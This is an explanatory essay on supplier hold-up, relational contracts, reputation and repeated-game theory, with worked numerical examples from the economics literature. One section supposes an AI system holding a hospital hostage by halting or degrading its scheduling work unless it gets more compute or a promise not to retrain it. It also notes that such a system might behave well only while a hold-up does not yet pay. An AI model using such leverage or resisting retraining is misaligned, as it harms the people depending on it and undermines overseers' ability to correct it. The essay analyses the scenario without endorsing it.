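# Reputation and repeated dealing as restraints on supplier hold-up, and why they fail near the end

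## What is supplier hold-up, and what is a relational contract?

Supplier hold-up occurs when a customer has come to depend on a supplier and the supplier threatens to withhold supply or performance unless it gets better terms. Economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in dealings between firms, such as a coal mine and the power station next door. Most suppliers who could make such a demand don't, and the usual explanation is that they want the customer's future business. A relational contract is an understanding that no court enforces but both sides keep because they want to continue doing business. This explanation holds only if there will be future business and it is worth more to the supplier than the demand would bring in.

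### A house on leased land

The economist Benjamin Klein explains hold-up with the example of a builder who puts a house on land he rents on a short lease. Before he builds, several landowners compete to rent him a plot, which keeps the ground rent down. Once the house is built, he has to deal with the owner of the land under it. When the lease runs out, she can ask for far more than the going rent, and he may well pay, because otherwise he has to leave the house behind.

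Suppose that plots rent for $500 a month, that the finished house brings in $2,000 a month, and that the builder could salvage materials worth $300 a month to him if he pulled the house down and left. He keeps $1,500 a month if he stays at the going ground rent and $300 if he leaves, so the landowner can raise the rent by up to $1,200 before he does better by leaving. That $1,200 is the quasi-rent, the part of an investment's return that the investor would lose if he had to replace his partner. It is therefore the most that a hold-up can extract. The house is a relation-specific investment, meaning spending that is worth much more with one partner than with any other. A caravan would give the landowner almost no hold over its owner, who could tow it to another plot.

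The builder should have bought the land or signed a long lease first. Business deals are harder to protect because nobody can write down everything that might matter over ten years of supply. An agreement that leaves some of these matters open, or settles them in terms a court could not check, is called an incomplete contract. A supplier can use the gaps to demand more without clearly breaking the agreement.

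Even a clear term may not be much protection. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe a printer who threatens to pull his press out of a newspaper. Doing so would be illegal, and a judge might well forbid it, but the publisher has reason to take the threat seriously because even a short stoppage costs a newspaper a great deal. Suing afterwards is slow. The same authors mention Westinghouse, which had cancelled its contracts to supply uranium: nearly three years later the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the customers who had settled had taken substantially less than the contracts entitled them to. (Whether that was opportunism is another matter. They cite an analysis on which the two sides had foreseen the risk and shared it.)

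Courts can limit hold-up by cancelling an extortionate bargain or by controlling its price. Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup*, prefers price control in cases like a ship that needs a tow, because cancelling the bargain outright would also discourage the rescue. Controlling the price limits the hold-up and still lets the parties make a deal. This presumably works best where a judge can tell roughly what a fair tow costs.

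### Where the idea came from, and what hold-up wastes

The term "hold-up" comes from robbery. According to Brooks, in *The holdup game*, the economist John Commons used it in 1924 for bargaining that was extreme but legal, and Victor Goldberg brought it into modern economics. Shavell notes that Goldberg may have been the first to use it in the economics of contracts, and that writers on contract law often used it too.

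In *Regulation and Administered Contracts* (1976), Goldberg argued that economists had overstated their case against regulating industry, and that some apparent failures of regulation, such as limits on who may enter a market, could have a sound economic reason. Hold-up is one such reason. A firm choosing where to put a plant has several possible suppliers, but once it has built, the supplier it chose is partly sheltered from competition and can "hold up" its customer. Regulation can then protect what Goldberg called the customer's "right to be served".

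The economist Oliver Williamson had reached the same problem through the theory of the firm. He called the change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation". In a UBS profile of Williamson, the economist Oliver Hart illustrates it with a coal mine. Any power company in the country could build next to the mine, so the market is competitive at first. Once one company has built there, it and the mine are stuck with each other.

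Klein and colleagues showed in 1978 how to measure the amount at risk from hold-up. In their example, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs its owner $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would earn him the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The remaining $3,000 depends on the press staying where it is. But a second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500, so the first can force the price down by at most $2,000 before the owner switches customers. Klein and colleagues call the $3,000 the quasi-rent and the $2,000 its "appropriable" part. From here on, "quasi-rent" means only the appropriable part, because only that part is open to hold-up.

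The example also shows that either party can hold up the other. Here the customer squeezes the supplier, whose press is already in place, while in the newspaper case the supplier squeezes a customer who can't miss an edition. Neither needs to be a monopolist in the usual sense. Even if the printing trade is easy to enter, the publisher still has to rely on this press this week.

When the landowner raises the rent by $1,200 a month, she gains what the builder loses. Hold-up is wasteful because a builder who expects it may not build at all. Suppose the house costs him $1,000 a month to build and finance. At the going ground rent he clears $500 a month and goes ahead. If he expects her to take the whole $1,200 quasi-rent, he would lose $700 a month, and if he expects her to take half of it, he would still lose $100. So he doesn't build, even though the house would have been worth more than it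 cost.

Brooks says that theorists generally use "hold-up" to mean that people invest too little because they expect someone else to take part of the return. Klein and colleagues also include the cost of precautions against it. For example, a publisher may pay for a standby press it would not otherwise need, carry larger stocks, or choose less suitable equipment because it could be used with another partner.

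It is harder to establish how often suppliers hold up buyers. Brooks calls hold-up well defined in theory but elusive in practice, and the example economists cite most, Fisher Body's alleged hold-up of General Motors, is seriously disputed.

One remedy is common ownership, and Klein and colleagues expect more of it where the quasi-rent is larger. They observe that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and print anywhere, generally don't. But a firm can't buy every company it depends on, so in most dealings it relies on an incomplete contract and the other side's wish to keep its business.

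### Agreements that no court enforces

*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) made it clearer how far firms rely on that wish. Macaulay, a law professor in Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. He found that firms often planned their big transactions with care and then ignored the paperwork when something went wrong. One purchasing agent told him that you telephone the other man and deal with the problem, and don't read clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again".

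All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to cancel freely, paying only for the seller's major expenses, though the law would also have made them pay the seller's lost profit. Seven people said that their firms regularly used a type of supply contract that was probably unenforceable in Wisconsin, and none of them thought it mattered. Only five of the 12 purchasing agents he interviewed had ever been in a contract dispute with lawyers on both sides, and none had been through a trial.

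One packaging manufacturer fits the theory of hold-up especially well. It printed each customer's design on its product, which nobody else could then use, so every order was a small relation-specific investment. The firm checked a sample of its orders and found that it had failed to agree terms, or to form a binding contract at all, in 75% of those from 1953 and 59.5% of those from 1956. It stayed in business despite being exposed to hold-up on most of its sales.

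Macaulay called his study preliminary and warned of sampling bias, since nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin and many made machinery. In a comment published with the article, William Evan of MIT asked how common such dealings were and under what conditions firms did turn to contracts. He also thought Macaulay had given too little weight to differences in bargaining power. That criticism seems fair, since a small supplier that never invokes its contract with a giant customer may do so because it trusts the customer or because it is too weak to object.

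Lawyers coined the term "relational contract" for arrangements of this kind, and economists later adopted it. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, distinguishes external enforcement by a court or other authority from self-enforcement, where each party does its part because of how the other would respond later. Most real contracts rely on both. He also warns against assuming that self-enforced agreements are vague or unwritten, since many agreements that no court would enforce are detailed documents. Klein uses the term "self-enforcing range" for the conditions under which neither side gains by breaking such an agreement.

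A firm that breaks a relational contract risks two losses, both of which worried Macaulay's businessmen. The customer it has held up may take its orders elsewhere, and other firms may hear of it, at a trade association meeting or through a credit rating agency, and refuse to deal or insist on a discount. The loss of the customer's own orders doesn't depend on publicity, but it is only as large as the business the two firms would still have done together. Damage to reputation can outlast the relationship, provided that outsiders find out, can work out who was to blame, and have somewhere else to go. A supplier that is about to lose a customer anyway is therefore restrained only by its reputation with other firms, while a supplier whose dispute stays private is restrained only by the risk of losing that customer's orders.

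Macaulay's evidence doesn't show that fear of either loss kept people honest, because he also reports a widely held norm against going back on a deal, and salesmen and purchasing agents who had known each other for up to 25 years. He comes closest to separating these motives when he discusses dealers whose manufacturer had cancelled their franchise. He thought wrongful termination of a franchise was perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts, partly because a cancelled dealer has no future business with the manufacturer to protect. This suggests that the prospect of future business discourages lawsuits, but such a dealer has also just lost a great deal of money, which is reason enough to sue.

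### Repeated games in plain words

Game theorists study the influence of future business with a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can base each decision on what happened before. Watson traces the core of the theory to the late 1950s. Suppose that Klein's landowner has many plots and that the builder wants to build one house a year, each on a short lease. If she holds him up over the first house, he builds the next one on someone else's land. She must therefore weigh one large gain against the ordinary rent from all the houses he won't build on her land.

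The result depends on how much she values later rent today. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of $1 received one period from now, and it lies between 0 and 1. With a δ of 0.9, $100 due next year counts as $90 and $100 due the year after as $81. δ can also include the chance that the relationship survives. If she values a certain $1 next year at $0.95 today, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the builder will go bankrupt by then, her δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. An impatient supplier and one who expects the customer to disappear are therefore alike in the theory, because both put little weight on future business.

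Now suppose that she has exactly ten plots and both of them know it. Game theorists analyze this case by backward induction, which means solving the game from its last period to its first. Once the tenth house is up, she has no further building to protect, so she will take all she can. The builder can work this out, so he won't build on the tenth plot. That makes the ninth house the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to the eighth, and so on back to the first. Klein and colleagues say in a footnote that no transaction that relies on trust survives if both sides know which period is the last. Taken literally, this means that a relationship with a known end never starts, but most people don't behave that way.

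### When the supplier is the AI system

The supplier of an AI system is ordinarily the company that sells access to it. If a hospital rebuilds its scheduling around the system and the company then triples the price, that is the familiar kind of hold-up, and the company risks losing other customers or being sued. In a less familiar case, the system itself makes the demand. It stops doing the scheduling, or threatens to do it badly, unless people give it something it is aiming for, perhaps more computing power or a promise not to retrain it. The company that sells the system could then be a victim along with the hospital.

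That would be more than a figure of speech only if the system had aims beyond the task and its users could neither make it resume work nor replace it quickly. If its aims differed from those its developers and users intended, the system would be misaligned. Under those conditions, much of the vocabulary applies. The procedures that the hospital has rebuilt are a relation-specific investment, and what it would lose by switching is the quasi-rent. External enforcement fits poorly, because a court can fine the company but has no obvious way to fine the system. The relationship would have to rely mostly on self-enforcement, which would depend on how much the system stood to gain from staying in use and keeping people's trust.

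A supplier's leverage is the amount it could extract by a hold-up at a given moment. A system might serve the hospital well for years while its leverage was modest and it had much future use to lose. That record would be equally consistent with a system that would never make a hold-up demand and one for which the demand had not yet been worth making. Does good conduct while the hospital depends on the system predict good conduct when the system's leverage is greatest?

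## When is future business worth enough to stop a hold-up?

A supplier's good conduct predicts future good conduct only if its reasons for behaving well still hold. If its only reason is that it wants future business, game theorists can work out exactly when that reason holds with a little algebra.

### The basic condition

Suppose a supplier earns a profit of π in each period it deals honestly with a customer. It could instead hold the customer up in one period and take G, after which the customer would leave for good. G replaces that period's π rather than adding to it.

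Honest dealing is worth π now, δπ for the next period, δ²π for the one after that, and so on. Call the total V. One period from now the supplier will face exactly the same prospect again, so V = π + δV, which gives V = π/(1 − δ). The supplier therefore refrains if

G ≤ π/(1 − δ).

With a δ of 0.9, the right-hand side is ten times π, so a supplier that earns $100,000 a year from a customer would turn down any hold-up worth less than $1 million. At a δ of 0.95 the limit is $2 million, and at 0.5 it is $200,000.

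The limit is very sensitive to δ when δ is high. If the customer has a one-in-ten chance of going bankrupt each year, a δ of 0.95 falls to 0.855, and the limit falls from $2 million to about $690,000. All of this assumes the relationship has no known end.

The profit in this condition, π, is what the supplier earns above what it could get by using the same people and machines elsewhere, which differs from the profit in its accounts. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed why the difference matters. They wrote about sellers who pass off poor goods as good ones, but such a seller makes the same comparison as a supplier considering a hold-up. When many identical sellers compete, they drive the price down to cost. An honest seller then earns nothing above cost, so π is zero and any gain from cheating, however small, is worth taking.

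Klein and Leffler's solution is a price above cost. Say a good electric motor costs $10 to make, and a poor one that looks the same costs $6. At a price of $10, an honest maker earns nothing, while a cheat makes $4 a motor until the buyers find out. At $10.20, the honest maker earns 20 cents a motor for as long as it stays honest. If the interest rate is 5% and buyers reorder once a year, 20 cents a year from next year onward is worth $4 today, which is what the cheat saves. So $10.20 is the lowest price at which cheating is no more profitable than honesty. Klein and Leffler compare the extra 20 cents to "protection money". This calculation assumes that the cheat sells no more motors than the honest maker. They also let the cheat expand its output, and find that a high enough price still deters cheating under most plausible cost conditions.

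A premium like this attracts new sellers, who can't compete by cutting the price, because a buyer who knows the costs will take a lower price as a sign of a poor motor. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete instead by spending on things that would be worth little if they lost their customers, such as a sign with the firm's name on it or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending can absorb the whole premium and leave the firm with only a normal return. The firm still has a lot to lose, because it can't get the money back if it cheats. A supplier with modest profits may therefore have good reason not to cheat if it has sunk a lot into the business.

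Growth also gives a supplier more reason to behave. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing sales needs a smaller premium to keep it honest. In the condition above, if π grows by 5% a year, the limit at a δ of 0.9 rises from ten times current profit to about 18 times. If π shrinks by 5% a year, the limit falls to about seven times.

### A supplier the customer cannot leave

So far the customer has always left after a hold-up. If it can't, the supplier goes on earning something from it, say π′ a period. The supplier then refrains only if

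G + δπ′/(1 − δ) ≤ π/(1 − δ).

The same condition is easier to read as G − π ≤ δ(π − π′)/(1 − δ). On the left is what the supplier gains this period over its ordinary profit. On the right is the present value of what it loses afterwards. For a supplier that ordinarily earns $100,000 a year and has a δ of 0.9, the limit falls quickly as π′ rises:

| What the supplier still earns each year after a hold-up | Largest hold-up that future business deters |
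|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| $50,000 | $550,000 |
| $80,000 | $280,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 |

In the last row the limit equals one year's ordinary profit, so future business does not deter a hold-up. The supplier will carry out any hold-up that brings in more than it would have earned that year. If the customer has to accept the worse terms permanently, as Klein's builder might with his ground rent, π′ is higher than π, and a hold-up is profitable even if it brings in nothing extra in the first year.

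A customer's dependence weakens the restraint in two ways. It raises G, because the quasi-rent grows as the supplier becomes harder to replace, and it raises π′, because the customer has to keep buying after a hold-up. Suppose that at first a hold-up would bring in $400,000 and the customer would then leave. The limit on G is $1 million, so the supplier does not hold the customer up. The customer then comes to rely on the supplier more heavily, until a hold-up would bring in $700,000 and the supplier would still earn $60,000 a year afterwards. The limit falls to $460,000, so the hold-up pays. Neither change would have been enough by itself, because $700,000 is below the old limit and $400,000 is below the new one.

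A customer that looks only at how much the supplier could take in a hold-up will therefore underestimate the danger. It also needs to know how much business it would still give the supplier afterwards, which it may never have considered.

### Alcoa and Essex

Future business restrains customers too, and Klein used a real dispute to show the limits of that restraint. In 1967 the aluminum producer Alcoa agreed to turn alumina supplied by Essex, a maker of aluminum wire, into molten aluminum at Alcoa's Indiana smelter. The contract ran to the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it to 1988. The price started at 15 cents a pound. Three cents of that covered Alcoa's production costs other than labor and was tied to an official index of wholesale prices.

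The federal judge who heard the dispute, Teitelbaum (1980), found in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc* that Alcoa had worked out the pricing with the help of the economist Alan Greenspan and had checked that the index had tracked its costs in the past. Alcoa hoped to make a profit of about 4 cents a pound, and could foresee that the index might make this about 3 cents higher or lower. From 1973, however, higher oil prices and new pollution controls drove up the cost of electricity, the main non-labor cost of smelting. By 1978 the index was about twice its 1967 level, while Alcoa's non-labor costs were 5.7 times theirs. Alcoa lost more than 10 cents a pound that year, or $8.6 million. Around June 1979, Essex was reselling surplus aluminum for about 73 cents a pound, after paying about 36 cents. The judge found that Alcoa stood to lose more than $75 million over the rest of the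 contract.

Klein reads this as Essex holding up Alcoa without needing to break their contract. Essex only had to insist on the contract's wording after it had stopped producing the kind of price both firms had intended.

To show when a firm would do this, he gives each side a private sanction, meaning what it would lose in future dealings and in reputation if it held the other up. His hypothetical figures are $5 million for Essex and $8 million for Alcoa. He then considers the deviation, which is how far events have moved the contract price from what the firms intended. It is positive when the contract's wording favors Essex and negative when it favors Alcoa.

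At a deviation of $4 million, Essex would gain $4 million by enforcing the contract as written but lose $5 million, so it lets Alcoa adjust the price. At $6 million, Essex would gain more than it loses, so it holds Alcoa up. When the wording favors Alcoa instead, Alcoa gives way unless the deviation exceeds $8 million. The self-enforcing range therefore runs from minus $8 million to plus $5 million.

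If the deviation is $6 million, Alcoa can preserve the arrangement with a side payment of $1 million. Essex gives up $6 million by adjusting the price but keeps future dealings and a reputation worth $5 million to it, so the payment covers the difference. Alcoa ends up $5 million better off than under the hold-up, even before counting the value of keeping the relationship.

This works less well with the real sums. If Essex had stood to gain $75 million and to lose $5 million, Alcoa would have had to pay it $70 million to adjust the price. Alcoa might as well have sued. (Klein treats the $75 million as Essex's windfall, while in the judge's opinion it is Alcoa's projected loss, and the two needn't be equal. Klein also dates the resale prices to 1973, but the opinion has 1979.)

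The judge's figures also show a small accommodation, a temporary surcharge that gave Alcoa an extra 2 cents a pound in 1976 and 1977 and half a cent in 1978, about $3.5 million in all. Alcoa claimed that the heads of the two firms had agreed at a meeting in July 1975 to go further and replace the index with Alcoa's actual costs. Essex denied this, and Judge Teitelbaum rejected the claim, but he still ruled that Alcoa was entitled to a change in the contract.

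The firms compromised while Alcoa's losses were small and went to court when they were large, as Klein's account would predict. But Essex may also have sincerely believed it was only keeping to the bargain. It argued in court that Alcoa had accepted the risk of being wrong about its future costs, and someone who reads the contract as a way to divide risk could reasonably agree.

### The relationship's total value sets the limit

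Klein takes the sanctions as given, while Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, derive them from what each party would earn with and without their informal agreement. In their model, a supplier makes something that is worth more to one customer than to anyone else. Both can see how well it turned out, but no court can, so the customer can only promise to pay a bonus for good work. If either breaks the agreement, the other never relies on its word again. They may still trade, but only at a price they negotiate at the time.

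A supplier that breaks its word therefore keeps a fallback income. If it owns the equipment and what it produces, it will keep its word only if what it gains now by reopening the price is no more than the present value of the difference between its income under the understanding and its fallback income. This is the same condition as for a supplier the customer can't leave, written in different symbols.

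The customer faces a similar test, and Baker and colleagues combine the two. An understanding can survive only if the supplier's largest possible gain from breaking its word, plus the customer's, is no more than the present value of what the relationship produces beyond the best fallback.

Suppose that the relationship earns the two firms together $100,000 a year more than the fallback. At a δ of 0.9, losing that surplus from next year onward costs them $900,000 in today's money. If the supplier could gain at most $600,000 by breaking its word and the customer at most $200,000, the firms can divide the surplus so that both stay honest. They might give $70,000 a year to the supplier and $30,000 to the customer, which makes their losses from a breach $630,000 and $270,000. If the customer's possible gain rises to $400,000, the two gains total $1 million, which is more than the $900,000 they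 would lose, so no division works and the firms have to promise each other less.

Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) showed that this kind of limit applies more generally, including when the supplier knows its own costs better than the customer does or when the customer can't see how hard the supplier works. As a result, simple bonuses often work best when effort is hidden. The value of the relationship caps the gap between the highest and lowest payments, so the customer should use the whole gap, paying the highest amount for any result above a certain standard and the lowest for anything below it.

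The same logic applies to Klein's example if the sanctions consist entirely of lost future profit. By shifting $1 million of that profit from Alcoa to Essex, the firms could move the self-enforcing range to run from minus $7 million to plus $6 million. The range would still be $13 million wide, so no division of future profit could have made it cover $75 million.

Who owns the machine and the part affects how much each firm can gain by breaking a deal. Imagine a part that is worth $100 to the customer and that the supplier could sell elsewhere for $20 in some years and $60 in others. If the two firms split the gain from trade evenly, they will bargain to a price of $60 when the outside price is low and $80 when it is high. Suppose they would rather have a steady price of $70. If the supplier owns the machine and the part, it has a reason to hold out for $80 when the outside price is high,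 and the customer has a reason to insist on $60 when it is low. If the customer owns both, it can pay the supplier a regular salary of $70, and a change in the outside price gives neither of them a reason to reopen the deal because the supplier has no part to withhold. If they instead want the payment to move between $60 and $80 with the market, an independent supplier can charge the going price, but a customer that already owns the part has a reason not to pay the extra $20 when the outside price is high.

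Baker and colleagues conclude that a firm that brings a supplier in-house can't reproduce the market's incentives, because it would be too tempted to break its promises. Klein and colleagues had earlier treated common ownership as a remedy for hold-up. It still is, but the employee now has to trust the owner to pay the promised bonus.

Baker and colleagues also show that even a mediocre market outside the firm can rule out a better informal agreement inside it, because neither side loses much by breaking its word if both have a tolerable fallback. Alternatives therefore have a mixed effect on hold-up. A good alternative makes it easier for the customer to leave, but the supplier loses little from that if it has a good alternative of its own.

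### When other customers find out

A supplier that holds up one of its many customers can lose orders from the others too. Klein and Leffler assume that reputation works about as well as it could. In their model, buyers know which firm made each product and pass on news of cheating at no cost. By the next period, every buyer has heard about the cheating and stops buying from the firm, and none ever forgets. The firm can't start again in the same industry under another name.

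Suppose that the supplier earns R a period from its other customers and that a hold-up would cost it a share s of that business from the next period onward. It now refrains if

G ≤ π/(1 − δ) + δsR/(1 − δ).

If π is $100,000, R is $1 million, δ is 0.9 and every other customer leaves, the limit rises from $1 million to $10 million. But a customer leaves only if it hears about the hold-up, blames the right firm and can act. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, s is one-eighth and the limit is about $2.1 million.

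Klein and Leffler already describe some of this weakening in their footnotes. When buyers can't tell which firm made a product, the damage from one firm's cheating spreads across the industry, so that firm bears only part of it. When news travels slowly, buyers forget, or new buyers who haven't heard keep arriving, a firm can cheat for longer, so the price premium has to be higher.

Blame is probably harder to assign after a hold-up than after the sale of a bad motor. A businessman who read about Alcoa and Essex could reasonably have concluded that Essex was exploiting an accident, or that Alcoa was trying to get out of a bargain that had gone wrong. A supplier that wants better terms can usually point to some cost that has risen.

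Even customers who blame the right firm will complain but keep buying from it if they depend on it as heavily as the customer it held up. Dependence across a whole market therefore lowers s for the same reason that it raises π′.

Reputation also protects customers less if the supplier can hold them all up together. In Klein and Leffler's model, the cheat deceives every buyer in the same period because nobody finds out until the next. A supplier with ten identical customers puts the other nine at risk if it holds up one. If it holds up all ten at once, it gains ten times G and loses ten times the future profit from one customer, so the comparison is the same as with a single customer. Reputation adds no further deterrent, because each customer would leave after being held up anyway.

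### Would the customer carry out the threat?

All these conditions depend on the customer making the supplier worse off after a hold-up, when the money is already gone. If the supplier is still the best one available, the customer harms itself by leaving, and a supplier that realizes this has little reason to take a threat to leave seriously.

The problem doesn't come up in the market that Klein and Leffler describe. Other sellers offer the same motor at the same price, so a disappointed buyer loses nothing by going to one of them. It leaves because it expects more bad motors if it stays, not to punish the seller. Klein can give a similar reply for closer relationships. The customer learns from a hold-up that the relationship is worth less than it had thought, so leaving may now be in its own interest.

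The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it fits poorly with the rest of Klein's account, in which a hold-up occurs when events push an otherwise reliable partner outside its self-enforcing range. A customer who accepts that account should expect the supplier to behave well again once conditions return to normal, and so has no reason to leave. The reply is more persuasive if the hold-up reveals something lasting about the supplier, such as that it has a low δ or keeps its word only while that is profitable.

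A customer may also stay with a supplier that it expects to treat it worse. Suppose that a customer gains $500,000 a year from dealing with its supplier before any hold-ups, now expects hold-ups to cost it $200,000 a year on average, and would gain only $100,000 a year from the next-best supplier. Staying is still worth $300,000 a year, so the customer would lose $200,000 a year by leaving.

The punishment in Baker and colleagues' model is easier to believe because the customer stops trusting the supplier but can keep buying from it. If neither side expects the other to keep informal promises, neither gains by keeping its own, so distrust can last without requiring a sacrifice from either side. But both would be better off if they restored trust, so the supplier could apologize and offer a discount. If the supplier can count on the customer to accept, the threat of losing the customer's trust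 does little to deter a hold-up.

A customer that can't leave can still hold larger stocks, put every detail into the contract, place new business elsewhere or help a second supplier get started. These steps all cost money, but they are more credible than a threat to leave because the customer now wants them for its own protection.

A slow departure can still deter a patient supplier. Suppose that a customer needs three years to bring in a replacement and pays the ordinary price until then. For the supplier that earns $100,000 a year and has a δ of 0.9, the limit falls from $1 million to about $760,000. If the replacement takes ten years, the limit is still about $410,000. Both figures are probably too high because they assume that the supplier behaves well in the meantime, which it has less and less reason to do once it can see that the customer is leaving.

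## What changes when both sides know the relationship will end?

If a customer needs ten years to replace its supplier, the supplier will have no more business with that customer to protect once the ten years are over. If both sides know the end date and think through what it implies, the prospect of future business may stop restraining the supplier altogether, even in the first year.

### From the last year back to the first

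Suppose a supplier earns $100,000 a year from honest dealing and has a discount factor (δ) of 0.9. In any year it could instead take $400,000 in a hold-up, after which the customer would leave. The contract runs for exactly ten years, and neither firm expects to deal with the other after that.

If the customer keeps relying on the supplier until something goes wrong, the supplier does best to delay a hold-up. A hold-up this year brings in $400,000, while honest dealing this year followed by a hold-up next year is worth $460,000 today. The supplier would therefore deal honestly for nine years and hold the customer up in the tenth.

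The customer can do the same calculation, so it makes sure it no longer relies on the supplier by year ten. Good conduct in year nine then can't win the supplier any later business, so the hold-up moves back to year nine and, by the same reasoning, to year one, as it did with the landowner's ten plots. The customer therefore refuses to deal at all if it still can, but if it already depends on the supplier, it faces a hold-up straight away.

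In theory, a hundred-year contract would fail in the same way as a ten-year one, because the argument doesn't depend on the contract's length. But a longer contract requires more reasoning. In year ten the supplier only has to compare two sums of money. In year nine it has to believe that the customer has already made that comparison, and in year eight it has to believe that the customer expects it to believe this. By year one the chain of beliefs is so long that a sensible person might doubt whether the other side is following it.

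### Selten's chain store

Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) gives an example whose reasoning is easy to follow but hard to accept. A chain has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it makes 1 and the chain makes 5. If it enters, the chain can either share the market, in which case each makes 2, or start a price war, in which case both make nothing.

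In the 20th town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. As the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains, a reputation for fighting is then worthless in the 19th town, because everyone knows the chain will share the 20th. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain makes 40. If it instead fought the first five rivals, scared off the next 12 by doing so, and shared the last three towns, it would make 66. Most people would probably try something like this, and most rivals would probably expect them to.

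Selten's chain store wants a reputation for fierceness and a supplier wants one for honesty, but both accept a loss now to influence what others expect later. Selten called the gap between the formal reasoning and plausible behavior a "disturbing disagreement" and thought theorists would have to allow for limited rationality to explain it. He suggested that people make decisions at several levels, so someone can understand the backward argument and still not act on it.

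Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed instead that a player should put a probability on every later choice in the game, as in an ordinary decision under uncertainty, and then work backward. In year nine, the supplier above would behave well if it saw at least an 83% chance that good conduct would persuade the customer to rely on it again in year ten. That is a high probability to expect when the customer knows that year ten is the last. In earlier years, with more profit ahead, a smaller chance would be enough.

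### A known date and a constant risk

Now suppose that the contract has no fixed end date, but has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each year. It still lasts ten years on average, but the supplier's prospects are the same every year, so it has no known last year from which to reason backward. The risk of ending only lowers the supplier's δ from 0.9 to 0.81. This reduces the largest hold-up that future business deters from $1 million to about $526,000. That is still more than $400,000, so the supplier behaves well for as long as the contract lasts.

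Experimenters study this difference with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Cooperating corresponds to honoring an understanding, and defecting to a hold-up. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeatedly against a computer program that they knew would cooperate until they defected and never cooperate after that. Players earned 75 a round while they cooperated, 120 in the round in which they first defected, and at most 30 a round from then on. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more on average if the chance of another round is above one-half. Since that chance stayed constant during a game, a player with good reason to cooperate in round one had equally good reason in round 20.

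Players cooperated more when another round was more likely. Among university students in the main experiment, 10% cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 0.1, and 76% when it was 0.7. But even though the end was uncertain, many who started by cooperating later defected in a round they seem to have guessed would be the last, and they did this more often as they gained experience.

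Duffy and colleagues also note that a player facing the same program for a known number of rounds should cooperate until the last round and only then defect. Defecting in the last round brings 75 + 120 = 195 over the final two rounds, against 120 + 30 = 150 for defecting one round earlier. A known end therefore eliminates only one round of cooperation if the other side is certain to cooperate until someone defects. Cooperation breaks down earlier only when each side expects the other to defect first.

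Pairs of people also cooperate less when they know which round is the last. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó (2002) compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) review such experiments in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and report that Dal Bó's players cooperated much more in the first round when the end was random, even though the games had the same expected length. This favors open-ended supply contracts, although a contract with six months' notice has a known last day once either side gives notice.

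### When the supplier might be honest

The backward argument also assumes that the customer is sure the supplier will hold it up in the last period. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that rational players can cooperate despite a known end if they have some doubt about each other's options, motives or behavior. A customer may think the supplier could be a committed type, which keeps its word whatever the incentives. An opportunist, which keeps its word only while doing so is profitable, then has a reason to imitate the committed type, because a single hold-up would reveal what it is.

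In an example with two periods and no discounting, the customer decides each period whether to rely on the supplier. If it doesn't, both get nothing. If it does and the supplier honors the understanding, each gets 1. If the supplier instead holds the customer up, the customer loses 1 and the supplier gets 2. The customer initially believes there is a 1/3 chance that the supplier is committed to honoring the understanding.

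In a single dealing, the customer would not rely on the supplier. An opportunist would certainly hold the customer up, so relying would gain the customer 1 with probability 1/3 and lose it 1 with probability 2/3, an average loss of 1/3. Relying is worthwhile only if the customer puts the probability that the supplier is not an opportunist at 1/2 or more. The last of two periods is just like a single dealing, so the customer will rely on the supplier then only if its belief has risen from 1/3 to at least 1/2.

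If every opportunist held the customer up in period one, any one of them would do better by honoring. The customer would conclude that a supplier that honored was committed and would rely on it again, so the opportunist would collect 1 now and 2 later instead of just 2 now. If every opportunist honored in period one, any one of them would do better by holding the customer up. Honoring would give the customer no new information, so its belief would stay at 1/3 and it would not rely on the supplier in period two. The opportunist would finish with 1 when it could have had 2.

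An opportunist therefore has to be unpredictable. If it honors with probability h, the customer's belief after a period of honest dealing is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2h/3) = 1/(1 + 2h).

With h at 1/2, the belief rises to exactly 1/2, so the customer expects neither a gain nor a loss from relying. If the customer then relies half the time, an opportunist that honors in period one can expect 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. An immediate hold-up would also bring 2, so the opportunist has no reason to change its odds of honoring.

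The customer therefore expects honest dealing in period one with probability 2/3, of which 1/3 comes from committed suppliers and 1/3 from opportunists. Relying gains it 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average, so it relies, although it would have refused a single dealing with the same supplier. An opportunist will still hold the customer up three times out of four, usually in period one.

With these payoffs, each extra period halves the belief the customer needs at the start, from 1/2 with one period to 1/4 with two, 1/8 with three and less than one in a thousand with ten. Extra periods also delay the risk of hold-up. Starting from a belief of 1/3, an opportunist in a ten-period relationship honors for certain in the first eight periods, honors half the time in the ninth, and holds the customer up in the tenth if the customer is still relying on it. Starting from a belief of only 1%, it honors for certain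 until seven periods are left, whether the relationship lasts ten periods or a hundred.

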